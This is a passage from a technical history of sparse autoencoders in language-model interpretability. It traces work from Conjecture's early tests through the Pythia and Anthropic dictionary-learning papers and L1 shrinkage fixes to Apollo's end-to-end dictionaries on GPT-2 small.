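The theorem requires exact reconstruction, a firm limit on the number of active directions and a dictionary of the right size, which are much cleaner conditions than those of a trained autoencoder. An L1 penalty discourages active directions without capping their number, and it also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's near-perfect result to its firm limit, the kind the theorem assumes.

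Hillar and Sommer's guarantee also requires a very large number of vectors. If the vectors are drawn randomly, it requires k + 1 examples of every possible combination of k features, which is about 1.7 trillion vectors for 512 features with five active at a time. Conjecture's success with much less data suggests that far fewer may be enough to recover the features, but the guarantee doesn't cover realistic amounts of data. It also doesn't apply if a network has no fixed set of feature directions.

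### A small language model

Conjecture then trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters on text from Wikipedia. Its residual stream has 256 entries, and each of its MLP layers has 1,024 neurons. Conjecture trained autoencoders of many sizes on the neurons' activations and applied the three tests. As the results for the second layer show, the plots did not look like those for the artificial data, which suggests that the artificial data were not a good model of real activations.

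| Test | Artificial data | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Appear when the dictionary or penalty is too large | None, even in the largest dictionaries |
| Flat region in the loss | Overlaps with the settings that recover the features | A sharp drop near 1,024 latents and a flat region near 32,000, but no clear peak |
| Agreement between dictionaries | Very high at good settings | Never above about 0.4 |

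The low agreement is the most damaging of these results. It means that dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions, so by Conjecture's premise, most of the dictionaries had to be wrong. The plot contained a faint band of higher agreement, like the one in the artificial data, but the band may have continued beyond the largest dictionary.

In the dead-latent test, none of the largest dictionary's 102,400 latents had died. If latents die once they outnumber the features, the layer had to have more than 102,400 features, or over 400 for each of the 256 dimensions of the residual stream. Conjecture thought this was conceivable because the model's vocabulary alone had about 50,000 tokens, but it called the evidence very weak and tentative.

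The latents might have survived for other reasons. Conjecture recognised that random noise in the activations could have given spare latents something to respond to. The useless latents may also have needed more training to die out. Dividing the penalty by J may have contributed as well, because at the same α a unit of latent activity is penalised a hundredth as much in a dictionary of 102,400 latents as in one of 1,024. Sharkey later regretted publishing a specific figure. He had the impression that many people had read too much into it despite the warnings around it.

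Conjecture listed several possible reasons for the mismatch. The autoencoders may have been too small or may not have finished training. The artificial data had no background noise, little superposition and perhaps the wrong correlations and frequencies. The artificial features could also have negative entries, while the activations of MLP neurons are mostly positive. Conjecture could fix all of these problems by training for longer or making better data.

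Another of its explanations is that real language models might have no consistent ground truth features, because a distribution over directions might represent a feature better than any single direction does. If the direction for "legal text" varies a little from one input to the next, no single latent would match it on every input. A large dictionary could use several latents to cover the range of directions, and a larger one could use more latents spaced more closely, so the two would never learn the same set of latents. Conjecture suggested imitating this by randomly varying the directions in the artificial data.

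One reader proposed the opposite check of running the method on data that clearly have no large set of sparse features, such as a dozen clusters of points or points scattered evenly over a square. If the autoencoder seemed to find many features there too, its findings in a language model would be less convincing. Sharkey said he would be curious to see the results.

Conjecture also warned that interpreting the largest models this way might cost more than training them, especially for anyone who wanted to check a model repeatedly during training. An autoencoder with 102,400 latents for 1,024 neurons has about 210 million weights, 400 times as many as the MLP layer it describes and nearly seven times as many as the whole language model. Elhage and colleagues' alternative, building models without superposition, began to look more attractive to Conjecture, which thought that research on sparse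 coding might help with that too.

### The April 2023 update

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had little time for the project in the following months. On 30 April 2023 they released a short set of slides about work they did mainly in January and February. *Minor sparse coding update* describes a much smaller language model, with six layers but a residual stream of only 16 entries. The three researchers trained autoencoders on the 64 neurons of its third MLP layer.

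They also made the artificial data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions instead of two, and changed how the frequencies fell off from common to rare features. They dropped the test based on flat regions in the loss, which had been hard to read. This time the plots for the artificial data and the language model looked much more alike. They very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron, and suspected that the earlier mismatch had come from severely undertrained autoencoders.

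That explanation is plausible. The interim report's largest dictionary was trained on about 15 million activations, or roughly 150 per latent, and readers had raised the same concern. But the model, the artificial data and the set of tests had all changed at once, so we can't tell which change produced the better match. A network this narrow may also be an easier case.

The update was the project's first attempt to find out what the latents meant. The researchers looked at the passages that activated each latent most strongly and wrote a label for it. One latent responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to Greek letters and another to patients in medical texts. From a sample, they estimated that about 600 latents were easy to label.

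The slides list 31 randomly chosen latents. Six are labelled "polysemantic", four of them with a question mark. Another five combine meanings with no obvious connection, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im", and one may be dead. The other 19 make up about 60% of the list, which fits the estimate of 600 if the dictionary had around 1,000 latents. Many of these 19 respond to a single token or punctuation mark, so they are easy to label but reveal little about how the model works.

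Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other researchers had to rebuild the experiments. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, from June 2023, reproduced the results on artificial data with public code and mentioned further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. Two weeks later, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* reported the same core results as the April update in a transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream. Its autoencoders found many more directions than the activations had dimensions, and many of these directions closely matched ones in larger dictionaries.

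In artificial data, researchers can check that such agreement occurs when the true features have been found. In a transformer, they can see only that different training runs arrive at similar directions, which might happen for other reasons. The labels offered separate evidence, but they had no baseline yet. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that a next step was to show that latents have clearer single meanings than neurons or random directions do.

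## Do the recovered directions hold up in language models? The work of 2023

Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, who also publishes as Logan Smith, took up Conjecture's method in the summer of 2023 under Sharkey's supervision. They did so through SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. After reproducing the results on artificial data in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, they planned to move to larger models and check whether the directions were easier to interpret than neurons.

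Their small transformer helped explain why dictionaries of different sizes had seemed to disagree. In *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, Cunningham plotted each latent's best match separately instead of averaging. The scores fell into two groups, one close to 1 and one around 0.25 to 0.4, about what random directions would produce. Most latents in a dictionary of 512 had a nearly identical match in a larger dictionary. A dictionary of 2,048 had more latents with a close match, but they were a minority. A low average like Conjecture's may therefore hide a set of directions that the dictionaries agree on. Longer training raised the agreement only slowly, so undertraining may not explain all of the remaining mismatch.

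Many latents also seemed to have a clear theme, but Cunningham thought this meant little without a comparison with neurons and older decompositions. A language model has no planted features to check against, so researchers began to ask instead whether a person, or another language model, could work out what each latent responds to.

### Scoring explanations automatically

Earlier in 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had built a method for scoring explanations of neurons. Cunningham applied it to latents in July, in *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*. GPT-4 receives five passages that strongly activate a latent and generates an explanation. GPT-3.5 then receives only the explanation and predicts the latent's activation on each token of ten other passages, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted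 and actual activations, so a perfect explanation scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

GPT-4 explained one latent as responding to the dollar sign in financial data, and this explanation scored 0.38. The latent also responded to "£" and "€", so Cunningham thought a broader explanation would have scored higher. A low score can therefore result from a poor explanation even when the latent represents a single concept.

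High scores can mislead too. Some entries of the residual stream stay high throughout any passage full of numbers. The explanation "numbers" distinguishes such a passage from random ones, so it can correlate well across all ten passages without predicting which tokens within the passage have the highest values. On the mixed passages, Cunningham's first residual-stream latents scored no better than the stream's individual entries, but they scored better on the strong passages and the random passages taken separately.

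### The Pythia experiments

Cunningham, Ewart, Riggs, Robert Huben and Sharkey published the full paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, on 15 September 2023. They studied two small public language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 entries.

They used Conjecture's loss without dividing the penalty by the number of latents. They also used the same matrix for the encoder and the decoder, so each latent adds back the same direction that is used to detect it. They trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million activations, which took less than an hour on a single GPU. Conjecture had worried that this kind of analysis might take more compute than training the model itself, but here it took far less.

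In their main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used dictionaries with twice as many latents as the residual stream of Pythia-70M has entries. They scored 150 latents per dictionary against the stream's own entries, random directions, principal components and directions found by independent component analysis, an older method that looks for directions with unusually non-random activity. The latents scored far higher in the early layers, but by layer 4, counting from 0, independent component analysis did about as well, and in layer 5, the last, the latents were hardly better than the alternatives. Later latents may be harder to explain from the input because their main role is to affect the output, which GPT-4 did not see.

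The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, in arbitrary order, give an idea of what the scores mean.

| GPT-4's explanation (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

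The latents' average score is about 0.3, so they can beat every alternative and still be only partly explained. The fourth explanation also sounds polysemantic, although it has the highest score.

Cunningham and colleagues checked two ways the comparison might have been unfair. When they scored only random passages, all scores fell, but the latents stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. The latents might also have scored higher because each responds only above a threshold, which filters out interference, while a principal component responds to half of the space. Limiting the older methods to the same number of active directions per token as the latents removed only a small part of the latents' advantage.

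### Changing the model's answer

A readable latent might still play no part in the model's behaviour. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a version in which Vanessa replaces Bob and recorded how active each latent was. They then ran the original sentence and changed selected latents to their recorded values:

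x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here x is the residual-stream activation for the original sentence, fⱼ is the direction of latent j, and cⱼ and c̄ⱼ are that latent's values for the original and altered sentences. If latent j is 1 for the original sentence and 3 for the altered one, the edit adds 2fⱼ to x. The edit leaves latents outside the selected set unchanged.

An automated search over 50 examples ranked the latents by how much each moved the model's predictions towards those for the altered sentence. Cunningham and colleagues measured the remaining distance between the two sets of predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when they are the same. In layer 11 of 24, getting equally close took changes to fewer latents than principal components, and the total edit was smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, which suggests the benefit came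 from sparsity rather than from using an autoencoder.

This is better evidence than a label because it involves the model's output. But it covers one simple task, and the sparser dictionaries could not fully match the target predictions because they had lost some of the information in the activations, which a full set of principal components retains.

Individual latents also had sensible effects. One responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token. Cunningham and colleagues found it by searching for latents active on an apostrophe in a chosen sentence, so it shows what a dictionary can contain but not what a typical latent is like.

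### What readability left open

Dictionaries with fewer latents than the layer has dimensions were about as readable as larger ones but reconstructed the activations less accurately, so readability can't show that a dictionary is complete. Cunningham and colleagues also varied the strength of the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend that might mark a correct setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, which counts against the premise behind Conjecture's tests.

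The reconstructions also made the model's predictions worse. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's output, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a perplexity of 40 is equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

The team wrote in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, their summary of the paper, that they had not found all the features. They considered that some inputs might not be represented linearly at all. If so, the inputs with the largest errors would be counterexamples to the idea that features are directions.

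The method worked less well on MLP neurons, which Conjecture had studied. Many latents never became active. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the latents were active enough to score, leaving fewer usable latents than neurons.

### Anthropic's one-layer model

Anthropic published its own results on 4 October in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many as in the Pythia experiments, and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

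Anthropic had first tried to build models without superposition, the alternative that had begun to appeal to Conjecture. It trained networks in which only one neuron was active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why using an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model splits its prediction between two tokens whether or not it fires, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

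They also tried more powerful dictionary learning algorithms, but chose a sparse autoencoder partly because it is weak. A stronger algorithm might extract features that the network cannot access. An autoencoder resembles an MLP layer, so the features it extracts should be closer to those the network can use.

Bricken and colleagues looked for a metric of dictionary quality but wrote that they had none they trusted more than human judgement. One of them, Adam Jermyn, therefore rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He judged examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning if only its strongest examples are shown. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, with 0 meaning he could not form a hypothesis. The sample was small, with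 412 ratings across 162 latents and neurons.

A test on a larger sample gave a similar result. Anthropic's language model Claude read an explanation of a latent or neuron and had to say which tokens that latent or neuron makes more likely. Claude averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The most detailed evidence concerns a few latents chosen because a computer could check them. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is highly active. Even the closest neuron responds to a mixture of languages. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The autoencoder was not trained on the model's output, so this is independent evidence that the model uses the latent's direction.

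Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start to check whether such latents appear in more than one model. It had a matching Arabic latent, and the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. They also trained a dictionary on a model whose weights they had shuffled, and found little they could interpret except latents for single tokens. Later work gave less reassuring results for this kind of control, as the title of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* suggests.

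Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's performance, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading 79% as the share of the layer they had explained, because each further gain may need many more rare latents. They took no position on whether networks are made of features or features are only a convenient description. They also thought the "correct number of features" might not be meaningful, partly because larger dictionaries kept splitting broad latents into narrower ones.

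### Who credited whom

Cunningham and colleagues wrote that Conjecture's report had motivated their work. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey, Braun and Millidge with focusing on dictionary learning, particularly sparse autoencoders, while Anthropic was still exploring it as one of several approaches.

Huben wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that he thought both teams had followed Conjecture's lead, though he did not know how directly Conjecture's report had influenced Anthropic. Anthropic's Trenton Bricken had commented on the report before it was published. So although the two papers support each other's findings, the teams did not arrive at the method independently.

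### Sharkey's verdict on the 2022 report

After both papers had appeared, Sharkey estimated in a comment on Conjecture's report that it had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months, which he counted as a win. Two teams had built on the report at the same time, and he thought this partly vindicated Conjecture's much-criticised policy of publishing quick, rough results. He regretted the weak language-model results, the figure of 100,000 features and dividing the penalty by the number of latents.

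Sharkey expected sparse autoencoders to remain central to the field, but listed four faults. The most basic was that the autoencoders probably don't learn the features that matter most to the network's function. They find directions that can be separated in the activations, which may not be the divisions the network itself uses. He suspected the latents were too fine-grained. A reader of *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, the post that accompanied the April 2023 slides, had similarly noticed that the loss rewards a latent for helping to rebuild the activations, whether or not the model's output depends on that latent.

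Sparse autoencoders also gave no account of how latents interact. Cunningham and colleagues tried to use the weights to connect latents in layers 4 and 5 of Pythia-70M. They passed a layer 4 direction through the MLP and looked for similar directions in layer 5, but found no meaningful connections. They had to remove latents one at a time and observe the effect on later ones, which reveals connections only on the inputs they tried.

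Sharkey's third complaint was that the autoencoders in both papers did not handle attention heads that do several unrelated things well enough. His fourth was that the L1 penalty makes the latents' values too small.

### Why the L1 penalty shrinks values

One reader had thought an L1 penalty was exactly right for sparse reconstruction, and changed their mind after working through a simple case. Suppose an autoencoder has a single latent and should output the number 2, with the loss

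(x − 2)² + |x|

Answering 2 gives no error but a penalty of 2, for a total loss of 2. Answering 1.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 1.5, for a total of 1.75. For positive x, the slope of the loss is 2(x − 2) + 1, which is zero at x = 1.5, so the answer that minimizes the loss is 0.5 below the correct one.

With a true value g and a penalty of strength c, the best answer is g − c/2. The penalty takes the same amount off every value, so weak features suffer most. For c = 1:

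| True value | Value with the lowest loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |

In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) measured the effect in Pythia-70M. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the output of each of the model's six layers. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations.

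To fix this, they used the penalty to determine which latents were active, then corrected the latents' values without it. They froze the encoder, gave each latent an adjustable scaling factor, and trained the factors and the decoder on reconstruction alone. Because the encoder did not change, each latent was active on the same tokens as before. When they trained the encoder as well, the autoencoder lost much of its sparsity.

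The correction reduced the reconstruction error by about 9% and removed 24% of the increase in perplexity. Adjusting only the scaling factors, which should not change what the latents mean, reduced the error by 6% and removed 16% of the perplexity increase. Most of the damage to the model therefore had another cause, or at least one this method could not repair. Wright and Sharkey suggested that some features were missing from the dictionary and that interference made the encoder's readings noisy, which also biases values downwards.

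Their data only partly fit the simple theory. Weaker latents needed more scaling up, as predicted. But so did latents that were active more often, although the theory predicts that frequency makes no difference.

Anthropic also suspected that shrinkage was hurting its autoencoders' performance. Its *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) describes a penalty that levels off for large values, so it puts little pressure on strongly active latents to shrink. The new autoencoders kept more of the model's performance at the same sparsity, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret, and some were active on more than 10% of inputs. The researchers could not fix this and put the idea aside, although it had improved both quantities they could measure directly. They were more hopeful about Wright and Sharkey's approach.

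Later work changed the design of the autoencoder. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) separated choosing which latents are active from estimating their values, and applied the L1 penalty only to the choice. This solved shrinkage at typical settings in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and needed half as many active latents for a similar quality of reconstruction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupre la Tour and colleagues) used the TopK design, which needs no L1 penalty. Both designs still learn by reconstructing activations, so they don't address Sharkey's most basic complaint.

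## Must a feature affect the output? Apollo's end-to-end dictionaries

Researchers who treated a sparse autoencoder's latents as the network's features were assuming that the latents that best reconstruct activations are also the ones the network uses. Sharkey and a reader of Conjecture's April 2023 update had both questioned this assumption. The reader expected the method to find the most frequent features first, whether or not they were the most important.

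In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (May 2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues proposed a remedy. They trained autoencoders to preserve a language model's output instead of its activations. Sharkey, a co-author, had the idea, and Braun led the analysis at Apollo, with Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and with Jordan Taylor of the University of Queensland. They call a feature functionally important if it is important for explaining the network's behaviour on its training distribution, the kind of data it learned from.

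### A large direction that nothing reads

The part of an activation that matters most for reconstruction may have no effect on the output. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and no later layer uses it. The second is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it determines the output. When the second entry is 1, the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1. When it is 0, those probabilities are swapped. If it were set to 0.5, each word would get a probability of 0.5.

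An autoencoder with one latent can represent only one of the entries. The best it can do for the other is to output the average.

| Entry the latent represents | Average squared error | Prediction | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | Always 0.5 for each word | 0.37 |
| Second | 25 | Unchanged | 0 |

The KL divergence in the first row is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5). The first choice is a hundred times better by squared error, even though it destroys the only thing the network computes.

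A second latent would let the autoencoder represent both entries without conflict. Braun and colleagues accept that reconstruction would be a good enough target if a network had a small, finite set of features, since a large dictionary would find them all. They doubt that networks have such a set because of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones that usually point in similar directions. A latent for the word "by" might split into one for "led by" and another for "posted by". Each new latent improves the reconstruction a little, whether or not the network treats the two phrases differently.

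A large enough dictionary could have a separate latent for every activation in the data. Similarly, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes mathematically that a growing dictionary keeps refining its categories until each direction that occurs in the data has its own latent. Extra latents may therefore capture finer distinctions and still miss a weak direction that the output depends on.

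In GPT-2 small, the direction in which the activations before layer 10 vary most is much like the first entry in the example. The variation comes largely from extreme values at the first token of each passage. At all other tokens, Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's value along this direction with the value from a different passage. The predictions barely changed, with a KL divergence of 0.01, the lowest among the 30 directions with the most variance. An ordinary autoencoder still reproduced the direction faithfully. One region in a map of the latents contained 593 latents from the ordinary autoencoder that pointed away from this direction, and only 2 latents from an autoencoder trained on the output.

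Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random errors to GPT-2's activations and found that an error's size correlated only weakly with the change in the model's loss. An error's effect could vary by as much as a factor of 1,000 depending on its direction.

### Three losses

To train on the output, Apollo replaced the activation at layer l with the autoencoder's version and ran the rest of the network on it. Write a⁽ˡ⁾ for the original activation, â⁽ˡ⁾ for the replacement and cⱼ for the value of latent j. The original activation leads to next-token probabilities y, and the replacement leads to ŷ. The three losses are

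Local: ‖a⁽ˡ⁾ − â⁽ˡ⁾‖² + φ Σ cⱼ

End-to-end: KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ cⱼ

End-to-end plus downstream: KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ cⱼ + (β/(N−l)) Σₖ ‖a⁽ᵏ⁾ − â⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

N is the number of layers, and the last sum runs over the layers after l, up to N−1. All three use the same L1 sparsity penalty, with φ setting its strength.

The familiar local loss measures how accurately the autoencoder copies the activation at layer l, so minimizing it would select the first entry in the example. The end-to-end loss doesn't compare activations, so the autoencoder can drop the first entry without increasing the loss. Apollo kept the network's weights fixed during training. Alex Tamkin and colleagues had earlier trained similar dictionaries end to end, but they had to train the model alongside them to get adequate performance, which changes what the dictionaries are meant to explain.

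Apollo added the third loss because a replacement can produce the right output in a way the original network doesn't. Suppose a later layer adds up two entries, u and v, and v is always zero in the real network. The activation (3, 0) gives 3, but so do (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), so the KL term is zero for all three. The sparsity penalty is lower for (1.5, 1.5) than for (3, 0), because a single diagonal latent needs a value of only 2.1 to produce the former, while a latent along u needs 3 to produce the latter. The autoencoder would then learn a diagonal direction that gives the right output but that the network never uses.

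The downstream term penalizes such detours by comparing activations at every later layer. It leaves out layer l itself so that the autoencoder can still discard whatever has no further effect. But the third loss still rewards some reconstruction for its own sake. A transformer's residual stream carries information forward, so whatever is missing at layer 6 is also missing at layer 7 unless a block puts it back. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this loss may encourage the autoencoder to learn less important features. They set β to 0.05 in layer 10, compared with 2.5 in layers 2 and 6. The weak downstream term may be one reason the autoencoder could ignore the unused direction in layer 10.

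### The test on GPT-2 small

The main experiment used the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before layer 6, counting from 0. The stream has 768 entries, and each dictionary started with 60 times as many latents, or 46,080. Braun and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. They chose the general design to suit the local autoencoder, then reused it for the other two types, which should have favoured the local type.

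They measured the damage as the rise in cross-entropy loss, or how much worse the model predicts the actual next token with the autoencoder in place. Without an autoencoder, GPT-2 small's loss was 3.139. The three autoencoders they studied most closely raised the loss by roughly the same amount.

| Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
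| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local autoencoder needed about twice as many active latents per token as either end-to-end type. It also needed more live latents in total, meaning latents that activated at least once in 500,000 tokens. At the same L0, for values between 50 and 300, both end-to-end types raised the loss less than 45% as much as the local type did. The pattern was the same at layers 2 and 10 and in a much smaller model trained on simple stories.

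Braun and colleagues concluded that local autoencoders learn latents that are not the most important for explaining the network's performance. The difference in L0 is better evidence for this than the number of live latents. When they raised the learning rate, all three types ended up with fewer live latents and little loss in performance, so the count depends partly on how the autoencoders were trained. When they compared layer-6 autoencoders with an L0 of around 40, the purely end-to-end one had more live latents (25,000) than the local one (21,000).

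Training on the output took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training a local autoencoder. At layer 6, it took over 11 hours on one GPU, while the local autoencoder took under 5. As far as Apollo could tell, giving the local autoencoder more computation would not have closed the performance gap, since a larger dictionary and twice as much data made no noticeable difference to its balance between L0 and loss.

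### Were the latents still readable?

Latents that better preserve the model's output might be harder for people to understand, so Apollo scored the interpretability of about 200 latents per dictionary with the automated method Cunningham had used. The published comparison is between local dictionaries and those trained with the downstream term.

At similar L0, the average scores hardly differed in any of the three layers. At a similar rise in loss, the downstream type scored 0.08 higher in layer 2 and 0.10 higher in layer 6, with no clear difference in layer 10. This advantage probably came from having far fewer active latents per token in those comparisons, since it disappeared at similar L0. Apollo's test passages, unlike Cunningham's, all activated the latents strongly, so the scores could not show whether the latents had other meanings at weaker activations.

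The end-to-end dictionaries also seemed to split features less. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and that of its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The average was 0.04 higher in the local dictionary than in the downstream one, and 0.166 higher than in the purely end-to-end one.

They then mapped the latents of the local and downstream dictionaries so that similar directions lay close together, and examined the latents in some regions. In one region, the downstream latents responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts, while the local ones distinguished "goes by", "led by", "step-by-step" and many others. The pattern reversed in a region for tokens that mark the start of a new text, which had 48 downstream latents and only 2 local ones.

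Some of the local dictionary's fine distinctions may matter to the output. One of its latents responded to full stops in recipes and made words like "Then" and "Afterwards" more likely. Another responded to full stops in technical writing and promoted "Additionally" and "Specifically". This region contained 67 local latents and only 3 downstream ones. Distinguishing a recipe from a manual can help a model predict the next word, so a narrow latent is not necessarily useless.

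### The same output by another route

The purely end-to-end autoencoder did lead the model to its predictions by a different path through the later layers. Its reconstructions were much less accurate than the local autoencoder's at every later layer, even though the predictions were about equally good. Adding the downstream term reduced these errors to almost the same level as the local autoencoder's.

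Part of the difference was in length. At layer 6, excluding the first token, the purely end-to-end reconstructions were on average only 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 56% with the downstream term and 92% for the local type. Because GPT-2 normalises its activations, later layers can make up for much of this shrinkage, but it still changes the size of the reconstruction relative to what those layers add to it. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end types did much better, but the purely end-to-end one was still the worst.

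Two purely end-to-end autoencoders trained with different random seeds learned quite different directions, although they performed about equally well. Two local autoencoders with different seeds learned similar directions, and so did two trained with the downstream term. Many sets of latents can apparently produce the same output, but at most a few of them can match the network's internal computation.

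A reader of Apollo's forum post about the paper hoped the disagreement might be limited to the decoder. Many changes to a decoder's directions have little effect on the output, so these directions could differ by chance. If the encoders agreed, corresponding latents would still respond to the same tokens and show which parts of the input mattered. The reader later checked this with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens that activate both latents by the number that activate either. If two latents are each active on 100 tokens and share 50, the similarity is 50/150, or one third.

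The purely end-to-end dictionaries had much lower similarities than the others, even after the reader removed latents that had been active fewer than ten times. Using the encoder directions did not fix this either. The reader, who had hoped for the opposite, concluded that Apollo's original claim was right.

The downstream term therefore solved the worst problem, but it brought the latents closer to the local ones again. Some closely matched a latent in the local dictionary, while others were very different from anything in it. The stability of local latents also does not show that they are the right ones, since two runs may pick up the same patterns in the data.

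### When the measure becomes the target

The autoencoders of 2023 were trained only to reconstruct activations, so measuring how much they worsened a model's predictions was a separate check on their quality. End-to-end training optimises that same measure. It is therefore open to an objection based on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Braun and colleagues raised the objection themselves. They replied that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, and so should optimise for this directly. That is a good reason to choose the target, but it leaves the method without an independent check. If the objection is right, we would also expect failures where the score is good but the computation is wrong, and the unstable latents are this kind of failure.

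An autoencoder can even score well on the output without learning much. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with ones that had parts frozen at random values. Both kinds had similar effects on the model's cross-entropy loss and on the KL divergence from its original predictions.

Lee and Heimersheim tried a different measure of importance on Apollo's autoencoders in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). They took activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, pushed them along the direction of a randomly chosen latent and recorded how much the predictions changed. If end-to-end latents are more important to the model, pushing along them should have a larger effect.

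At similar L0, pushing along the purely end-to-end latents changed the output least. Local latents also had more effect than the downstream type for short pushes, though the difference shrank for longer ones. Lee, at Harvard, and Heimersheim, at Apollo, were surprised. They suspected that the purely end-to-end directions are spread too evenly through the space. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and pushing along random directions that don't match this pattern changes GPT-2's output less.

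Lee and Heimersheim's result is a reason for caution about purely end-to-end latents, but it doesn't settle whether the latents are functionally important in Apollo's sense, because they chose latents that were inactive in the passage. A latent for recipes might have little effect when added to a sentence about tax law and still be essential in a recipe. They also doubted that it was fair to compare autoencoders at equal L0, because end-to-end autoencoders explain more of the model's performance at the same L0.

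### Using gradients instead

Other researchers kept the aim but looked for cheaper ways to include the output. Olmo and colleagues continued to train on reconstruction and changed only how the autoencoder chooses its active latents. They started from the TopK design, but ranked the latents by

zᵢ + β zᵢ |dᵢ · g|

where zᵢ is the latent's value before the selection, dᵢ is its direction and g is the gradient of the model's loss. The gradient describes how the loss responds to a small change in the activation, so the second term estimates how much the latent matters to the prediction. Suppose one latent has a value of 2 and an overlap |dᵢ · g| of 0.1, and another has a value of 1 and an overlap of 0.5. Ordinary TopK prefers the first. With a large β, the second wins, because 1 × 0.5 is more than 2 × 0.1.

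In GPT-2 small, these autoencoders did slightly less damage to predictions than ordinary TopK ones at the same sparsity. Their latents were also better for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to an activation to change what the model writes. On average, steering with one of their latents raised the probability of its associated tokens by more than five times as much as steering with a TopK latent. The strongest latents of the two types had similar effects, so the gain came mostly from having fewer latents that did nothing.

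One drawback is that the loss depends on the actual next token, so the autoencoder selects its latents using information the network does not yet have.

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead used gradients to choose the layer. For each token, they found the layer whose activation mattered most to the prediction, then trained a single autoencoder on the selected activations. Replacing Llama-3.2-1B's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions lowered the model's loss at predicting text by 0.20. The improvement remained when they chose the layer using the model's top prediction rather than the true next token.

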